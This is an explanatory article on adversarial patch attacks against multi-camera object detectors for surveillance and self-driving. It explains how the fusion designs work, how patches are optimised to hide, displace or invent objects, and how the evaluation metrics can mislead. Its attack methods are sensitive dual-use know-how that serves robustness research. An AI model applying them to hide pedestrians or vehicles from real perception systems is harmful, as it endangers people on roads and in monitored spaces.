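# Adversarial attacks on object detection and localisation in multi-view video

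## How several cameras detect and locate one object

Object detection means finding objects of a given kind, such as people or cars, in an image and marking where each one is. One camera often does this badly in a crowd, because people partly or fully block one another from view. A multi-view detector combines images that several cameras recorded of one scene at the same moment into a single set of detections, with positions on the ground or in three-dimensional space. Self-driving vehicles, which carry a ring of cameras, and surveillance systems for open spaces both use such detectors. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to what the cameras record, such as a pattern on a shirt or car door, that an attacker has computed to make the detector err. Its effect depends a good deal on how the detector combines the views.

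### From a pixel to a place on the ground

A system can combine views only if it has a record of where each camera stands and how its lens maps the world onto the image. Engineers call the measurement of both calibration. The properties of the lens and sensor, such as the focal length, go into a 3-by-3 matrix $A$ (the intrinsic parameters). The camera's rotation $R$ and translation $t$ form a 3-by-4 matrix $[R\,|\,t]$ (the extrinsic parameters). Their product takes a point $(x, y, z)$ in the world to a pixel $(u, v)$:

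$$s\,(u, v, 1)^T = A\,[R\,|\,t]\,(x, y, z, 1)^T$$

where $s$ is a scale factor. The equation gives every visible point one pixel, but it does not run backwards, because a pixel corresponds to a whole line of points leading away from the lens. Hou, Zheng and Gould (2020), in *Multiview Detection with Feature Perspective Transformation*, remove the ambiguity with an assumption that suits pedestrians: whatever the pixel shows lies on the ground, at $z = 0$. The third column of the camera matrix then drops out. What remains is a 3-by-3 matrix, a homography, which maps one plane onto another and which one can invert. Every pixel below the horizon now has exactly one place on the ground.

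The assumption holds only for the feet. If a camera is 3 metres above the ground and a person 1.7 metres tall stands 10 metres away, the homography correctly places the feet at 10 metres, but it places the top of the head at about 23 metres, where the line from the lens over the head meets the ground. The body becomes a long smear that points away from the camera. *Multiview Detection with Shadow Transformer (and View-Coherent Data Augmentation)* (Hou and Zheng, 2021) compares this smear to a shadow cast by a lamp at the camera's position. A second camera smears the body in another direction, and the two smears cross at the feet. The crossing is good evidence that someone stands there, but not proof, because smears from two different people can also cross at an empty spot.

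### Detecting first or merging first

The most obvious design runs a separate detector on each camera and then merges the results. Philion and Fidler (2020) describe a version for vehicles in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*. A single-image detector processes every image, and the system then uses the camera calibration to rotate and translate each detection into the vehicle's coordinates. They say the design has some useful properties, such as being unaffected by the order of the cameras or their positions on the car. But the merging rule is not part of the network, so training cannot improve it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) also criticise separate processing in *BEVFormer* because it cannot capture information across cameras. A pedestrian who is half visible in two views may score too low to be detected in either, so the merged result omits the pedestrian.

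The alternative is to merge the views earlier, inside the network, by combining their image features (numbers that a neural network computes to summarise each small region of an image). Systems with fixed cameras do this by projecting the features onto a ground-plane map, a grid seen from above in which the detector marks where people stand. Vehicle systems build bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, a single grid around the car that holds features from all its cameras.

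Hou and colleagues measured how much detection depends on the stage at which camera views are merged. They used Wildtrack, the dataset behind most attack studies on fixed cameras. Its seven synchronised, calibrated cameras film people walking freely through a courtyard. The dataset covers an area of 12 by 36 metres, with about 20 people in each frame and an average of 3.74 cameras covering any given spot. The score is MODA, which is one minus the sum of misses and false detections divided by the number of people. Merging finished detections gave 68.2%, merging raw pixels gave 26.8%, and merging features gave 88.2%. Raw pixels did badly because projection separates neighbouring pixels, which carry an image's meaning together. All variants went through the same training, so the gaps reflect where the merging happens. The test is narrow, because the usual split keeps only the last 40 of Wildtrack's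 400 annotated frames for testing, which at two frames per second is twenty seconds in one courtyard.

### One pedestrian through MVDet

Hou and colleagues named the feature-merging network MVDet. Suppose a woman in the Wildtrack courtyard is in plain sight of two cameras, but another walker blocks a third camera's view of her.

MVDet first shrinks the seven images to 720 by 1280 pixels and passes each through ResNet-18, a small standard convolutional network, using the same weights for every camera. This produces one feature map per view, a coarse grid in which each cell holds 512 numbers. Those numbers depend on a wide region of the image around the cell, so the numbers in the cell at the woman's feet can carry information about her legs and coat, and a pattern on her chest can change them.

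MVDet then projects the features onto the ground, which it divides into 120 by 360 cells, each 10 centimetres square. For every cell, each camera's homography gives the matching position in that camera's feature map, and the network copies the feature from there. Cameras that do not cover the cell contribute zeros. The cell under the woman's feet therefore receives two features that describe her, one that describes the walker in front of her, and features or zeros from the remaining cameras. MVDet stacks these and appends the cell's two ground coordinates, which makes 7 × 512 + 2 = 3,586 numbers per cell.

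Three convolutional layers then turn the stack into the ground-plane map, which has one score per cell. A convolution applies the same learned weights at every position, and here each score draws on a neighbourhood of 15 by 15 cells, or 1.5 metres square. The neighbourhood helps to locate each person in a dense group. Without it, MODA on Wildtrack fell from 88.2% to 76.9%. MVDet discards every cell that scores below 0.4 and, among the remaining cells within half a metre of one another, keeps only the highest, which should leave a single peak for the woman.

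The loss, which is the number that training reduces, has two parts. One compares the merged map with a softened version of the true positions, and the other measures errors in finding heads and feet in each separate view. An attacker who knows the loss can increase both parts. *Learning to Select Camera Views* (2023) lists several later detectors that reuse this design's projection step. It also replaces the stacking with a maximum, so that each number in the merged map is the largest response from any camera. That version accepts any number of cameras, but one camera with an abnormally strong response can set the merged value alone.

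### What attention changes in MVDeTr

A convolution uses the same weights everywhere, but the smears on the ground point in different directions depending on the camera and the location. MVDeTr, the successor that Hou and Zheng introduced in 2021, keeps the ResNet-18 features and the projection but replaces the convolutional merging with attention. Attention is a weighted sum whose weights the network computes from each input. The original form compares every position with every other, which is too slow for seven large maps. MVDeTr instead uses deformable attention, a sparse kind in which the network predicts a few places to sample for each position and a weight for each place. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) call these predicted places pointers in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*.

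For ground position $p$, the update is

$$F_{\text{new}}(p) = \sum_{h} U_h \Big( \sum_{c,\,k} w_{hck}\, V_h\, F_c(p + d_{hck}) \Big)$$

Here $F_c$ is the projected feature map of camera $c$, $d_{hck}$ is the predicted offset of sample $k$, $w_{hck}$ is the weight of that sample, and the matrices $U_h$ and $V_h$ are learned in training. The index $h$ runs over heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism that can specialise. With 8 heads, 4 points per head and 7 cameras, the network uses 224 samples to update one position in one view. For the woman in the courtyard, some of those samples can lie along the smear that extends outward from her feet in a different direction for each camera, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

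MVDeTr reached 91.5% MODA on Wildtrack, 2.0 points higher than a variant trained the same way but with convolution in place of attention. This gain is modest for ordinary detection, though it was statistically significant over five runs. The change matters more to an attacker, because attention makes where the detector gathers evidence depend on the content of the images.

### Six cameras on a car

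Detection from a vehicle is different because the cameras point outward from one place, the objects of interest have height and heading as well as position, and the car itself moves. For the standard dataset, *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) drove two cars with identical sensors through Boston and Singapore. The dataset contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, with camera calibration and three-dimensional boxes marked around objects twice a second. *OmniScene* (2025) still treats it as a standard benchmark for perception, prediction and planning.

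On a nuScenes car, the five front and side cameras each cover 70 degrees and point 55 degrees apart, and the rear camera covers 110 degrees. If one ignores the short distances between the lenses, neighbouring cameras share 15 degrees, or 20 degrees where the rear camera is involved. Two cameras therefore cover about 100 of the 360 degrees around the car, and a single camera covers the other 260. Within a single frame, a pattern that fools one camera is often out of view of all the others, whereas in the Wildtrack courtyard two or three other cameras usually see it too.

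With so little overlap, a vehicle system cannot find distance by crossing lines of sight, and it has to infer distance from appearance. Philion and Fidler do so explicitly. In Lift-Splat-Shoot, the network predicts two things for each location in the feature map: a feature vector $\mathbf{c}$, and a probability $\alpha_d$ for each of a range of depths, in steps of one metre from 4 to 45 metres. It then places a copy of the feature at every depth along the line of sight, scaled by the probability:

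$$\mathbf{c}_d = \alpha_d\,\mathbf{c}$$

This is the "lift". If the network assigns a high probability to a car being 20 metres away, nearly all of the feature is placed at that distance. If the probability is spread over many distances, the feature is spread along the line in the same way. The "splat" adds up the features from all cameras that fall into each cell of a 200-by-200 grid with half-metre cells, and a second network processes the grid. "Shoot" is a planning step that tests candidate paths on the result. Philion and Fidler tested the method on segmentation, which means marking the cells that contain vehicles or road. Later detectors such as BEVDet and BEVDepth use estimated depth in a similar way to produce three-dimensional boxes.

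Li and colleagues object that every error in the depth estimate carries over into this kind of detection. Their BEVFormer avoids having to choose a depth for each pixel by starting from the grid instead. The grid is also 200 by 200, and each cell has a query, a learned vector that gathers information for that piece of ground. The network extends each cell into a vertical pillar with reference points at four heights. It uses the known camera matrices to project these points into the images that contain them, and deformable attention samples features around each projected point. The network then averages the results from those images, so a cell that only one camera covers depends entirely on that camera.

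BEVFormer also stores the BEV features from the previous moment. It shifts them to allow for the car's own motion, and the current queries sample them in the same way as they sample images. Since those earlier features drew on still earlier ones, traces of an object can persist after it has passed behind a lorry. Li and colleagues report that on nuScenes objects with at most 40% of their surface visible, average recall (the share of true objects found) was more than 6 points higher with this memory than without it. The average error in speed fell from 0.80 to 0.39 metres per second.

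BEVFormer's designers also fitted the Lift-Splat method into their own system with the same detection head. On the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines precision with several kinds of error (higher is better), it reached 0.397 on the validation set, against 0.448 for BEVFormer without memory and 0.517 with it. These are the designers' own comparisons, and they exclude later depth-based detectors. Both designs are still used as attack targets. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed their attack on BEVFormer and then tried it on other models, including Lift-Splat-Shoot.

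### What an attacker does

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, by careful calculation, to make a model err. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, study two main kinds. One adds a faint disturbance to every pixel, small enough to escape human notice. The other is the adversarial patch, which confines the change to one part of the image or object but may alter that part as strongly as it likes. In either case the calculation is training in reverse. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss $L$. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the disturbance $\delta$ to raise it:

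$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x + \delta),\, y\big)$$

where $f$ is the detector, $x$ the images and $y$ the true positions.

To follow the gradient of $L$, the attacker needs access to the network's internals. Alam and colleagues assume this white-box setting, since their attack requires access to the component of MVDeTr that predicts the pointers. In a black-box setting, the attacker lacks this access. In the version of Lyu and colleagues, the attacker knows only that the target relies on BEV features, computes the pattern on a different model, and hopes for model transfer, meaning that the pattern also works on a detector it was not optimised for. White-box results show what is possible against a fully known system, but they give little indication of how often an attacker without that knowledge would succeed.

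In both settings, each camera delivers the image its lens formed, at the right time, and the calibration matrices are correct. Lyu and colleagues rule out any change to the training data, the weights or the sensor configuration. The attacker controls the appearance of something in the scene, and digital patch experiments simulate this by editing only the pixels the pattern would cover.

The resulting failures take three forms on the ground-plane map. In hiding, the woman's peak falls below the threshold and the system does not report her. In displacement, the peak stays above the threshold but moves, so the system reports her in the wrong place. In creation, a peak appears where nobody is standing. On a vehicle, where the system outputs boxes, the same failures are a missing car, a car at the wrong distance and a car that does not exist.

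An attacker who makes a patch for an ordinary single-image detector optimises it only to raise that detector's loss. This training does not use the merged result from several cameras, even if the attacker later pastes the patch into all seven views of Wildtrack. In *Fool the Hydra*, Tarchoun, Alam and colleagues (2023) tested such patches and then optimised one against a whole multi-view detector. They placed copies of the patch on the people in every view, ran the detector, and computed the gradients of its single loss with respect to the pixels under each copy. They then updated the patch using the average of those gradients, so a change that helps the attack in one camera but hurts it in the others tends to cancel out. Such a patch is a coordinated perturbation, which is a set of changes in several views, places or frames that the attacker optimises together against one shared objective.

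The coordinated changes can use different patterns. Alam and colleagues use one patch to redirect MVDeTr's pointers and a second patch, placed where the pointers now lead, to cause the errors. A coordinated attack on pixels may be physically impossible, because it can change each view in a way that no single object would produce. A 3D-consistent attack requires the pattern to match what one physical object would look like from each camera. Zhu and colleagues attach the patch to a car in three-dimensional space and project it into each image, so that it appears with the right shape and position in neighbouring cameras and successive frames.

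The designs differ in where a pattern can take hold once it has entered an image.

| Design | Image features | Fusion | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors | The pattern must defeat the detector of each camera that could reveal the object | Only wrong or missing detections reach the merging rule | None |
| MVDet | Altered features land on the ground cells that match them | Convolution mixes them with features from clean views | None |
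| MVDeTr | As in MVDet | The pattern can also move the sampling points and their weights | None |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | The pattern can alter both the feature and its predicted depth | The grid adds up whatever arrives in each cell | None |
| BEVFormer | Queries sample the altered features | Averaging helps only where cameras overlap | Altered BEV features pass into the next frame |

In MVDet, an attack on one view leaves the features from clean cameras in the stack, so the attacker has to outweigh them. In MVDeTr, an attacker can also reduce the influence of the clean views, because the attention weights within each head sum to one across all cameras and any weight a pattern attracts is taken from those views. For Lift-Splat-Shoot, the depth estimate is the natural target for an attacker trying to displace an object, since a wrong depth moves the object along the line of sight without changing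 its direction. BEVFormer has no such estimate to corrupt, but an error in it can persist into later frames.

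## How detection and localisation failures are measured

With one person in a courtyard, it is easy to see whether an attack has removed her peak from the map, moved it or added a false one. A test on hundreds of people needs a rule for pairing detections with people, and the results depend heavily on that rule. A displacement of one metre goes unrecorded if a detection may lie up to two metres from the person, but counts as both a missed person and a false detection if the limit is half a metre.

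### Matching, precision and recall

An evaluation program pairs each detection with at most one true object of the same class, provided that the two are close enough. A pair is a true positive (TP). A detection without a partner is a false positive (FP), and an object without one is a false negative (FN), or miss. Two ratios follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

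Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector finds. Hiding objects lowers recall, creating false ones lowers precision, and displacing detections beyond the maximum distance allowed for a match lowers both. Both ratios also depend on the minimum confidence score for a detection to count, so they are hard to interpret without that score and the matching distance. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) uses a minimum score of 0.3 and a matching distance of 2 metres. It treats recall as more important for pedestrians and cyclists, because missing one is more dangerous than reporting one who is not there.

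"Close enough" can refer to overlap or to distance. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). For a predicted box $P$ and a true box $T$,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap T)}{\text{area}(P \cup T)}$$

which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Many image benchmarks accept a detection at an IoU of 0.5. The alternative is to measure the distance between the two centres on the ground. For an attack that displaces objects, the two measures can give opposite verdicts.

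### Ten pixels in the image, 0.8 metres on the ground

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels points horizontally from 3 metres above flat ground. A point at height $z$ and distance $d$ then appears $1000\,(3 - z)/d$ pixels below the horizon. If a person 1.8 metres tall stands 15 metres away, their feet appear 200 pixels below the horizon and the top of their head 80 pixels below it, so the correct box is 120 pixels tall.

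An attack now raises the bottom edge of the box by 10 pixels and leaves the other edges alone. The new box lies inside the old one, and the IoU is 110/120, or 0.92. By the usual image standard this is an excellent detection. But a system that places people by their feet now finds those feet 190 pixels below the horizon, which gives a distance of

$$d = \frac{1000 \times 3}{190} = 15.8 \text{ metres}$$

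The person's estimated position has moved back by 0.79 metres. If the attack lowers the edge by 10 pixels instead, the estimated position moves 0.71 metres closer, and the IoU is again 0.92.

The error grows quickly with distance. For a focal length $f$, a camera height $h$ and a small shift $\Delta v$ of the feet in the image,

$$|\Delta d| \approx \frac{d^2}{f h}\,|\Delta v|$$

At 5 metres, raising the bottom edge of the bounding box by 10 pixels shifts the person's estimated position by about 8 centimetres. At 30 metres, the shift is 3.3 metres, although the IoU is still 0.83. A score computed in the image, such as IoU, can therefore remain high even when an attack makes the estimated positions useless.

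A second camera makes such an attack harder. If it views the same person from the side, also at 15 metres, a displacement of 0.79 metres shifts them about 53 pixels across its image. To make the false position consistent across both views, an attacker has to produce a shift of 10 pixels in the first and 53 in the second.

Overlap on the ground has the opposite fault and is too strict for small objects. If a box of length $w$ shifts by a distance $s$ along its length, its IoU with the original box is $(w - s)/(w + s)$. For a pedestrian whose box covers 0.6 by 0.6 metres of ground, an error of 20 centimetres reduces the IoU to 0.5, and one of 60 centimetres reduces it to zero. The box of a car 4.5 metres long can shift 1.5 metres forward before its IoU falls to 0.5.

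When Caesar and colleagues designed the scoring for nuScenes, the published detectors they compared could not score above zero on pedestrians and bicycles with a required IoU of 0.5, so they could not be ranked on those classes. The nuScenes protocol instead matches predicted objects to real ones by the distance between their centres on the ground. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still follows this protocol, and cites as an advantage that it separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent.

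### MODA and MODP

Tests on Wildtrack use distance on the ground as well. The customary limit is 0.5 metres, and two MODA figures are comparable only if both rest on the same limit. For $N$ true people,

$$\text{MODA} = 1 - \frac{FN + FP}{N}$$

Every true person is either found or missed, so $N = TP + FN$ and $1 - FN/N = TP/N$, which is recall. The formula therefore becomes

$$\text{MODA} = \text{recall} - \frac{FP}{N}$$

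MODA is recall minus the number of false detections per person actually present. It is at most 1 and has no lower limit, since a detector can report any number of people who are not there.

Its companion for positional precision, MODP (multiple object detection precision), describes how close the matched detections are. In the form usual for ground-plane maps, with a matching distance $r$ and an error $d_i$ for each matched person,

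$$\text{MODP} = \frac{1}{TP} \sum_{i=1}^{TP} \Big(1 - \frac{d_i}{r}\Big)$$

A detection in exactly the right place contributes 1, and one that is 25 centimetres off contributes 0.5 when $r$ is half a metre.

Suppose a detector locates all 20 people in a frame exactly. If an attack hides one person, there is one miss, and MODA falls by 1/20, or 0.05. If the attack instead moves one person's detection by 0.8 metres, as in the camera example, the detection is too far away to match anyone. This counts as both a miss and a false detection, so MODA falls by 0.10. The table extends the example to larger groups, assuming that no displaced detection lands within half a metre of someone else.

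| Attack on 20 people | Recall | Precision | MODA | MODP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten people hidden | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ten people displaced by 0.8 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten false people created | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All twenty displaced by 0.4 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

If an attack displaces ten of twenty people beyond the matching threshold, MODA falls to zero even though the detector still places the other ten perfectly. Hiding ten people and inventing ten people give the same MODA, so MODA alone cannot identify the failure. An attack that moves everyone by 40 centimetres, within the threshold, leaves recall, precision and MODA unchanged and shows up only in MODP.

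When a study reports both recall and MODA, subtracting MODA from recall gives the rate of false detections. Tarchoun and colleagues report a recall of 93.2% and a MODA of 0.873 for MVDet on clean Wildtrack images, or about 6 false detections per hundred people. With the patch they optimised against the whole detector, recall falls to 27.1% and MODA to 0.229, or about 4 false detections per hundred people. A person detected more than half a metre from their true position would normally add a false detection, so very few of the missing people can have been displaced, and the patch works almost entirely by hiding people.

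### Average precision

MODA describes a detector at one cut-off score, while average precision (AP) covers all cut-off scores. The evaluation program sorts the detections by score and works down the list, computing precision and recall after each one. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

Suppose a scene contains four cars and a detector produces four detections. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the first, second and fourth detections are correct and the third is false, so the detector misses one car. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first car, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. Each car found adds a quarter to recall, so AP is about 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75) = 0.69. If an attack creates a false car with the highest score of all, the precisions become 1/2, 2/3 and 3/5, and AP falls to 0.44. The same false car at the bottom of the list would not change AP.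 The damage a false object does to AP therefore depends on how confident the detector is in it relative to the real ones.

AP depends only on the order of the detection scores. If an attack halved every score in the test set, AP would not change, but MVDet, which uses a cut-off of 0.4, would miss everyone whose clean score was under 0.8. AP is therefore useful for comparing detectors with different score scales, but it is a poor substitute for recall at the cut-off a working system would use.

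In nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues compute AP separately for ten classes and for four matching distances: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The mean over all of these is the mean average precision:

$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|D|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{d \in D} \text{AP}_{c,d}, \qquad D = \{0.5, 1, 2, 4\}$$

where $C$ is the set of classes. They leave out the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%, because those are noisy, and set AP to zero if nothing remains. The four distances grade a displacement in steps. An object reported 0.8 metres from its true place fails at 0.5 metres and passes at the other three, while one reported 3 metres away passes only at 4 metres. Displacement on nuScenes is therefore cheaper than on Wildtrack, where 0.8 metres already counts as complete failure.

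### The nuScenes detection score

Caesar and colleagues added five error metrics because mAP does not cover size, heading or speed, and measures position only in coarse steps. They compute each metric only for detections within 2 metres of a true object of the same class.

- Position error (average translation error, ATE) is the distance between the two centres on the ground, in metres.
- Size error is one minus the IoU of the two boxes after the program has aligned their positions and headings.
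- Heading error is the smallest angle between the predicted and true directions, in radians.
- Speed error is the size of the difference between the two velocities, in metres per second.
- Attribute error is the share of wrong answers to questions such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing.

The program averages each error over the classes to which it applies. With $E_k$ for the resulting mean error of kind $k$, the nuScenes detection score is

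$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \big(1 - \min(1, E_k)\big)\Big]$$

mAP makes up half the score, and each error makes up a tenth. If a detector does not reach 10% recall on a class, all of its errors for that class are set to 1.

In the comparison published with the dataset, the detectors PointPillars, which uses lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), and MonoDIS, which uses camera images, had almost the same mAP (30.5% and 30.4%). Their NDS differed much more (45.3% and 38.4%), mainly because MonoDIS made larger errors in position and speed.

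Hypothetical attacks on a detector that is perfect on clean images, with an NDS of 1, show how the score responds to different failures. An attack that hides half the objects in every class reduces mAP to about 0.44, but NDS is 0.72 because the remaining detections are still perfect. If the attack only moves every detected object by 1.5 metres, the detections fail to match at the 0.5 and 1 metre thresholds but match at 2 and 4 metres. The mAP is then 0.5, the position term contributes nothing, and NDS is 0.65. A shift of 5 metres leaves no matches, and NDS drops to 0.

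### Position error among the survivors

Because the position error excludes detections beyond the 2-metre limit, a strong displacement attack can produce a lower error than a weak one. A car reported 1.9 metres from its true position raises the error considerably, but one reported 2.1 metres away is not counted. Hiding objects can also lower the error, because those that a damaged detector still finds tend to be the easy ones, which it also places well. MODP has the same weakness, as the row for ten displaced people in the table shows.

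In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested detectors under natural disturbances and sensor failures rather than attacks. For BEVFusion, which combines cameras with lidar, they left the cameras working but removed all lidar points outside a 90-degree sector ahead of the vehicle.

| BEVFusion | mAP | Position error | NDS |
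|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and lidar | 0.685 | 0.29 m | 0.714 |
| Same model after loss of most lidar points | 0.079 | 0.50 m | 0.334 |
| Separate version trained on cameras alone | 0.356 | 0.67 m | 0.412 |

The degraded model has a lower position error than the intact camera-only version, though its mAP is less than a quarter as high. Its position error is probably lower because most of the objects it still finds are in the sector where lidar remains. NDS also makes the difference between the two models look smaller, because the five error terms contribute 0.29 of the degraded model's 0.334 and cover only the few objects it matched. TransFusion, another detector in the same test, had an even lower mAP of 0.034 but a slightly higher NDS of 0.347.

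The position error is also hard to interpret when a detector fails more completely, because any class below 10% recall receives an error of 1 by default. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked surround-view detectors with small changes to every pixel. Under one of their strongest attacks, a detector called PETR had an mAP of 0.009 and a mean position error of 1.00 metres. With so few correct detections, most classes had probably fallen below 10% recall and received the default value, so the mean is a poor measure of how far the attack moved the predicted positions.

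Position error under attack is informative only alongside recall at the same matching distance. It would be more direct to follow each object the detector found in the clean images and record whether the attacked detector places it correctly, misplaces it or misses it.

### Four meanings of success

The phrase "attack success rate" suggests a share of attempts. Four studies of attacks on multi-camera systems show how much its meaning varies.

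Tarchoun and colleagues use "success rate" to mean the relative fall in MODA. Their patch reduced MVDet's MODA from 0.873 to 0.229, a relative fall of (0.873 − 0.229)/0.873 = 0.738, which they report as a success rate of 73%. This success rate is not the share of people who disappeared. Recall fell by 66 percentage points, or 71% of its clean value, which is close to 73% only because the patch hides people rather than displacing them. In the example with 20 people, hiding ten would give a success rate of 50%, and displacing ten would give 100%.

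Lyu and colleagues report a success rate for their physical test, in which they covered a real car in printed camouflage. Of the cases in which a detector found the car in normal paint, they count the share in which it missed the car under camouflage, using an IoU threshold of 0.5 for detection. This excludes cars that the detector would have missed anyway. However, the normal and camouflaged cars come from separate sets of recordings, so ordinary variation can be counted as success. If a detector found the car in 80% of images, independently from one recording to the next, a second recording of the same normal paint would give a "success rate" of 20%. In simulation, Lyu and colleagues instead report AP by centre distance, so subtracting the physical results from the digital ones would not show how much less effective the attack is in the real world.

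A target's confidence score can also define success. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) insert a traffic cone into recorded driving scenes and alter it so that the detector overlooks it. Their target score is the highest confidence of any traffic-cone detection within 1 metre of the inserted cone, or zero if there is none. An attack succeeds if the cone scores at least 0.3 before the alteration and below 0.3 after it. If the detector places the cone 1.2 metres away or classifies it as another object, the result counts the same as if it had missed the cone entirely. Because success depends only on crossing the cut-off, a fall from 0.31 to 0.29 counts as a success but a fall from 0.90 to 0.31 does not.

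These measures all concern real or inserted objects that the detector should find. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues, 2023) instead studies creation, using a method called Transcender-MC to produce a flat pattern meant to make detectors report, for example, a stop sign. Three cameras in a row view the pattern, and each feeds its own single-image detector. A camera counts as fooled if its detector reports the intended class with a score above 0.5. An attack is strong if it fools all three cameras, weak if it fools two, and single if it fools one.

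They combine the number of fooled cameras, $n$, with the three detection scores, $s_1$ to $s_3$, in a multi-camera robustness score:

$$S = n\,(s_1 + s_2 + s_3)$$

$S$ runs from 0 to 9, and despite the name, a higher value means a more effective attack. If all three cameras report the false sign with a score of 0.6, then $S = 3 \times 1.8 = 5.4$. If two cameras report it at 0.95 and the third at 0.45, then $S = 2 \times 2.35 = 4.7$. The total confidence is higher in the second case, but $S$ is lower because one camera is below the cut-off. Raising that camera's score from 0.45 to 0.51 would increase $S$ from 4.7 to 7.2. The formula gives heavy weight to agreement between cameras, which is reasonable for a system that accepts a detection only when several cameras report it. But the formula does not include where each camera places the object, so three detections whose positions could not come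 from a single sign would still count as a strong attack.

The 0.8-metre displacement from the camera example shows how much the rules differ. In the row for Lyu and colleagues, IoU is assumed to refer to areas on the ground, and the car is assumed to be 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide.

| Study | What the rate describes | Condition for success | Object reported 0.8 m from its true place |
|---|---|---|---|
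| Tarchoun and colleagues | The whole test set | None; the rate is the relative fall in MODA | One miss and one false detection |
| Lyu and colleagues, real car | Cases detected in normal paint | No detection at IoU 0.5 | Success if the shift is sideways (IoU 0.41), failure if it is lengthwise (IoU 0.70) |
| Cui and colleagues | Cones with a clean score of at least 0.3 | Score within 1 m falls below 0.3 | Failure, unless the score also falls below 0.3 |
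| Răduţoiu and colleagues | One pattern at one distance from the cameras | Intended class scores above 0.5 in one, two or three cameras | Position plays no part |

A rate of 70% in one of these studies therefore can't be ranked against a rate of 50% in another. Even within a study, rates are sometimes not comparable. Cui and colleagues report that the same altered cone succeeds against BEVFusion in 22.9% of cases in one comparison and 21.1% in another, although its average score is identical in both. The rates differ because each comparison includes only placements where both objects being compared scored at least 0.3 when clean, so the set of eligible placements changes.

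### When the clean detector is weak

A relative drop divides the loss by the clean score, so it depends on how good the detector was before the attack. A poor detector can look robust because its score has little room to fall. Xie and colleagues tested two versions of BEVFormer without memory of earlier frames. The small version fell from an NDS of 0.262 to 0.132, a loss of 50%, and the larger one fell from 0.413 to 0.159, a loss of 62%. The small version is more robust by relative drop, but the larger one still scores higher under attack. The percentages are approximate because the clean scores come from the full nuScenes validation set and the attacked scores from a much smaller subset, so part of each drop may come from the choice of scenes.

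The benchmark of natural disturbances shows the same distortion without that problem. Xie and colleagues compute a resilience rate, which is the average NDS on disturbed images divided by the NDS on clean ones. The small BEVFormer without memory kept 77% of its clean score, more than any other camera-only detector in their main comparison, while the small version with memory kept 59%. Multiplying these rates by the clean scores gives average disturbed scores of about 0.20 without memory and 0.28 with it, so the version with memory was still the better detector on average in fog, darkness or snow. The benchmark's other measure divides each model's shortfall from a perfect NDS by that of a reference detector, DETR3D. On that measure, the small version without memory was 14% worse than DETR3D.

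With a fixed threshold, the bias can be reversed, and a weak baseline can make an attack look strong. BEVFusion uses lidar scans from several past moments, and Cui and colleagues compared three ways of adding the cone to these scans.

| Where the cone appears in the lidar data | Clean score | Attacked score | Fall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current scan only | 0.327 | 0.191 | 0.136 | 77.9% |
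| Current returns copied into past scans | 0.395 | 0.246 | 0.149 | 58.6% |
| Returns computed separately for each scan | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.263 | 82.3% |

The success rate is 19 points higher in the top row than in the second, even though the score falls less. The clean cone in the top row averages only 0.327, just above the threshold of 0.3, so a small drop is often enough for the attack to succeed. The bottom row is the most realistic simulation, because a moving car's scanner hits a different part of the cone each time. The clean cone is also most likely to be detected in that row. An experimenter who left out the past scans would have reported a similar success rate for an attack that lowered the score by about half as much.

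Simulation can also lower the baseline. Lyu and colleagues found that detectors trained on real images did much worse in their simulator, even without an attack. They therefore trained each model further on 500 simulated samples, with settings different from those of the test. The five detection models then had clean APs between 0.51 and 0.75 on the normally painted car. Without this extra training, any fall in AP would have reflected both the camouflage and the detectors' lack of training on simulated scenes.

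Any patch covers some of the object, so even a detector with a high clean score can fail because the view is blocked rather than because the pattern is adversarial. Xie and colleagues compared the patches they transferred from one detector to another with a random pattern of the same size. The difference between the two scores measures how much the optimised pattern adds to the effect of blocking the view.

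## Why a patch that works in one view can fail in another

A patch can hide a person from one camera and have no effect on another, even when both run the same detector, because each camera records a different image of the pattern. Part of the difference is simple geometry, and the rest comes from lighting, obstructions and the shape of the body, which are much harder to predict.

### What changes between two cameras

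Take a flat patch and its normal, the line at right angles to its surface. A distant camera on that line sees the patch at its full width $w$. If the camera moves around the patch until its line of sight makes an angle $\theta$ with the normal, the visible width shrinks to

$$w' = w\cos\theta$$

while the height stays the same. This narrowing is called foreshortening. At 30 degrees the patch keeps 87% of its width, at 60 degrees exactly half, and at 75 degrees about a quarter. At 90 degrees the camera sees only the edge.

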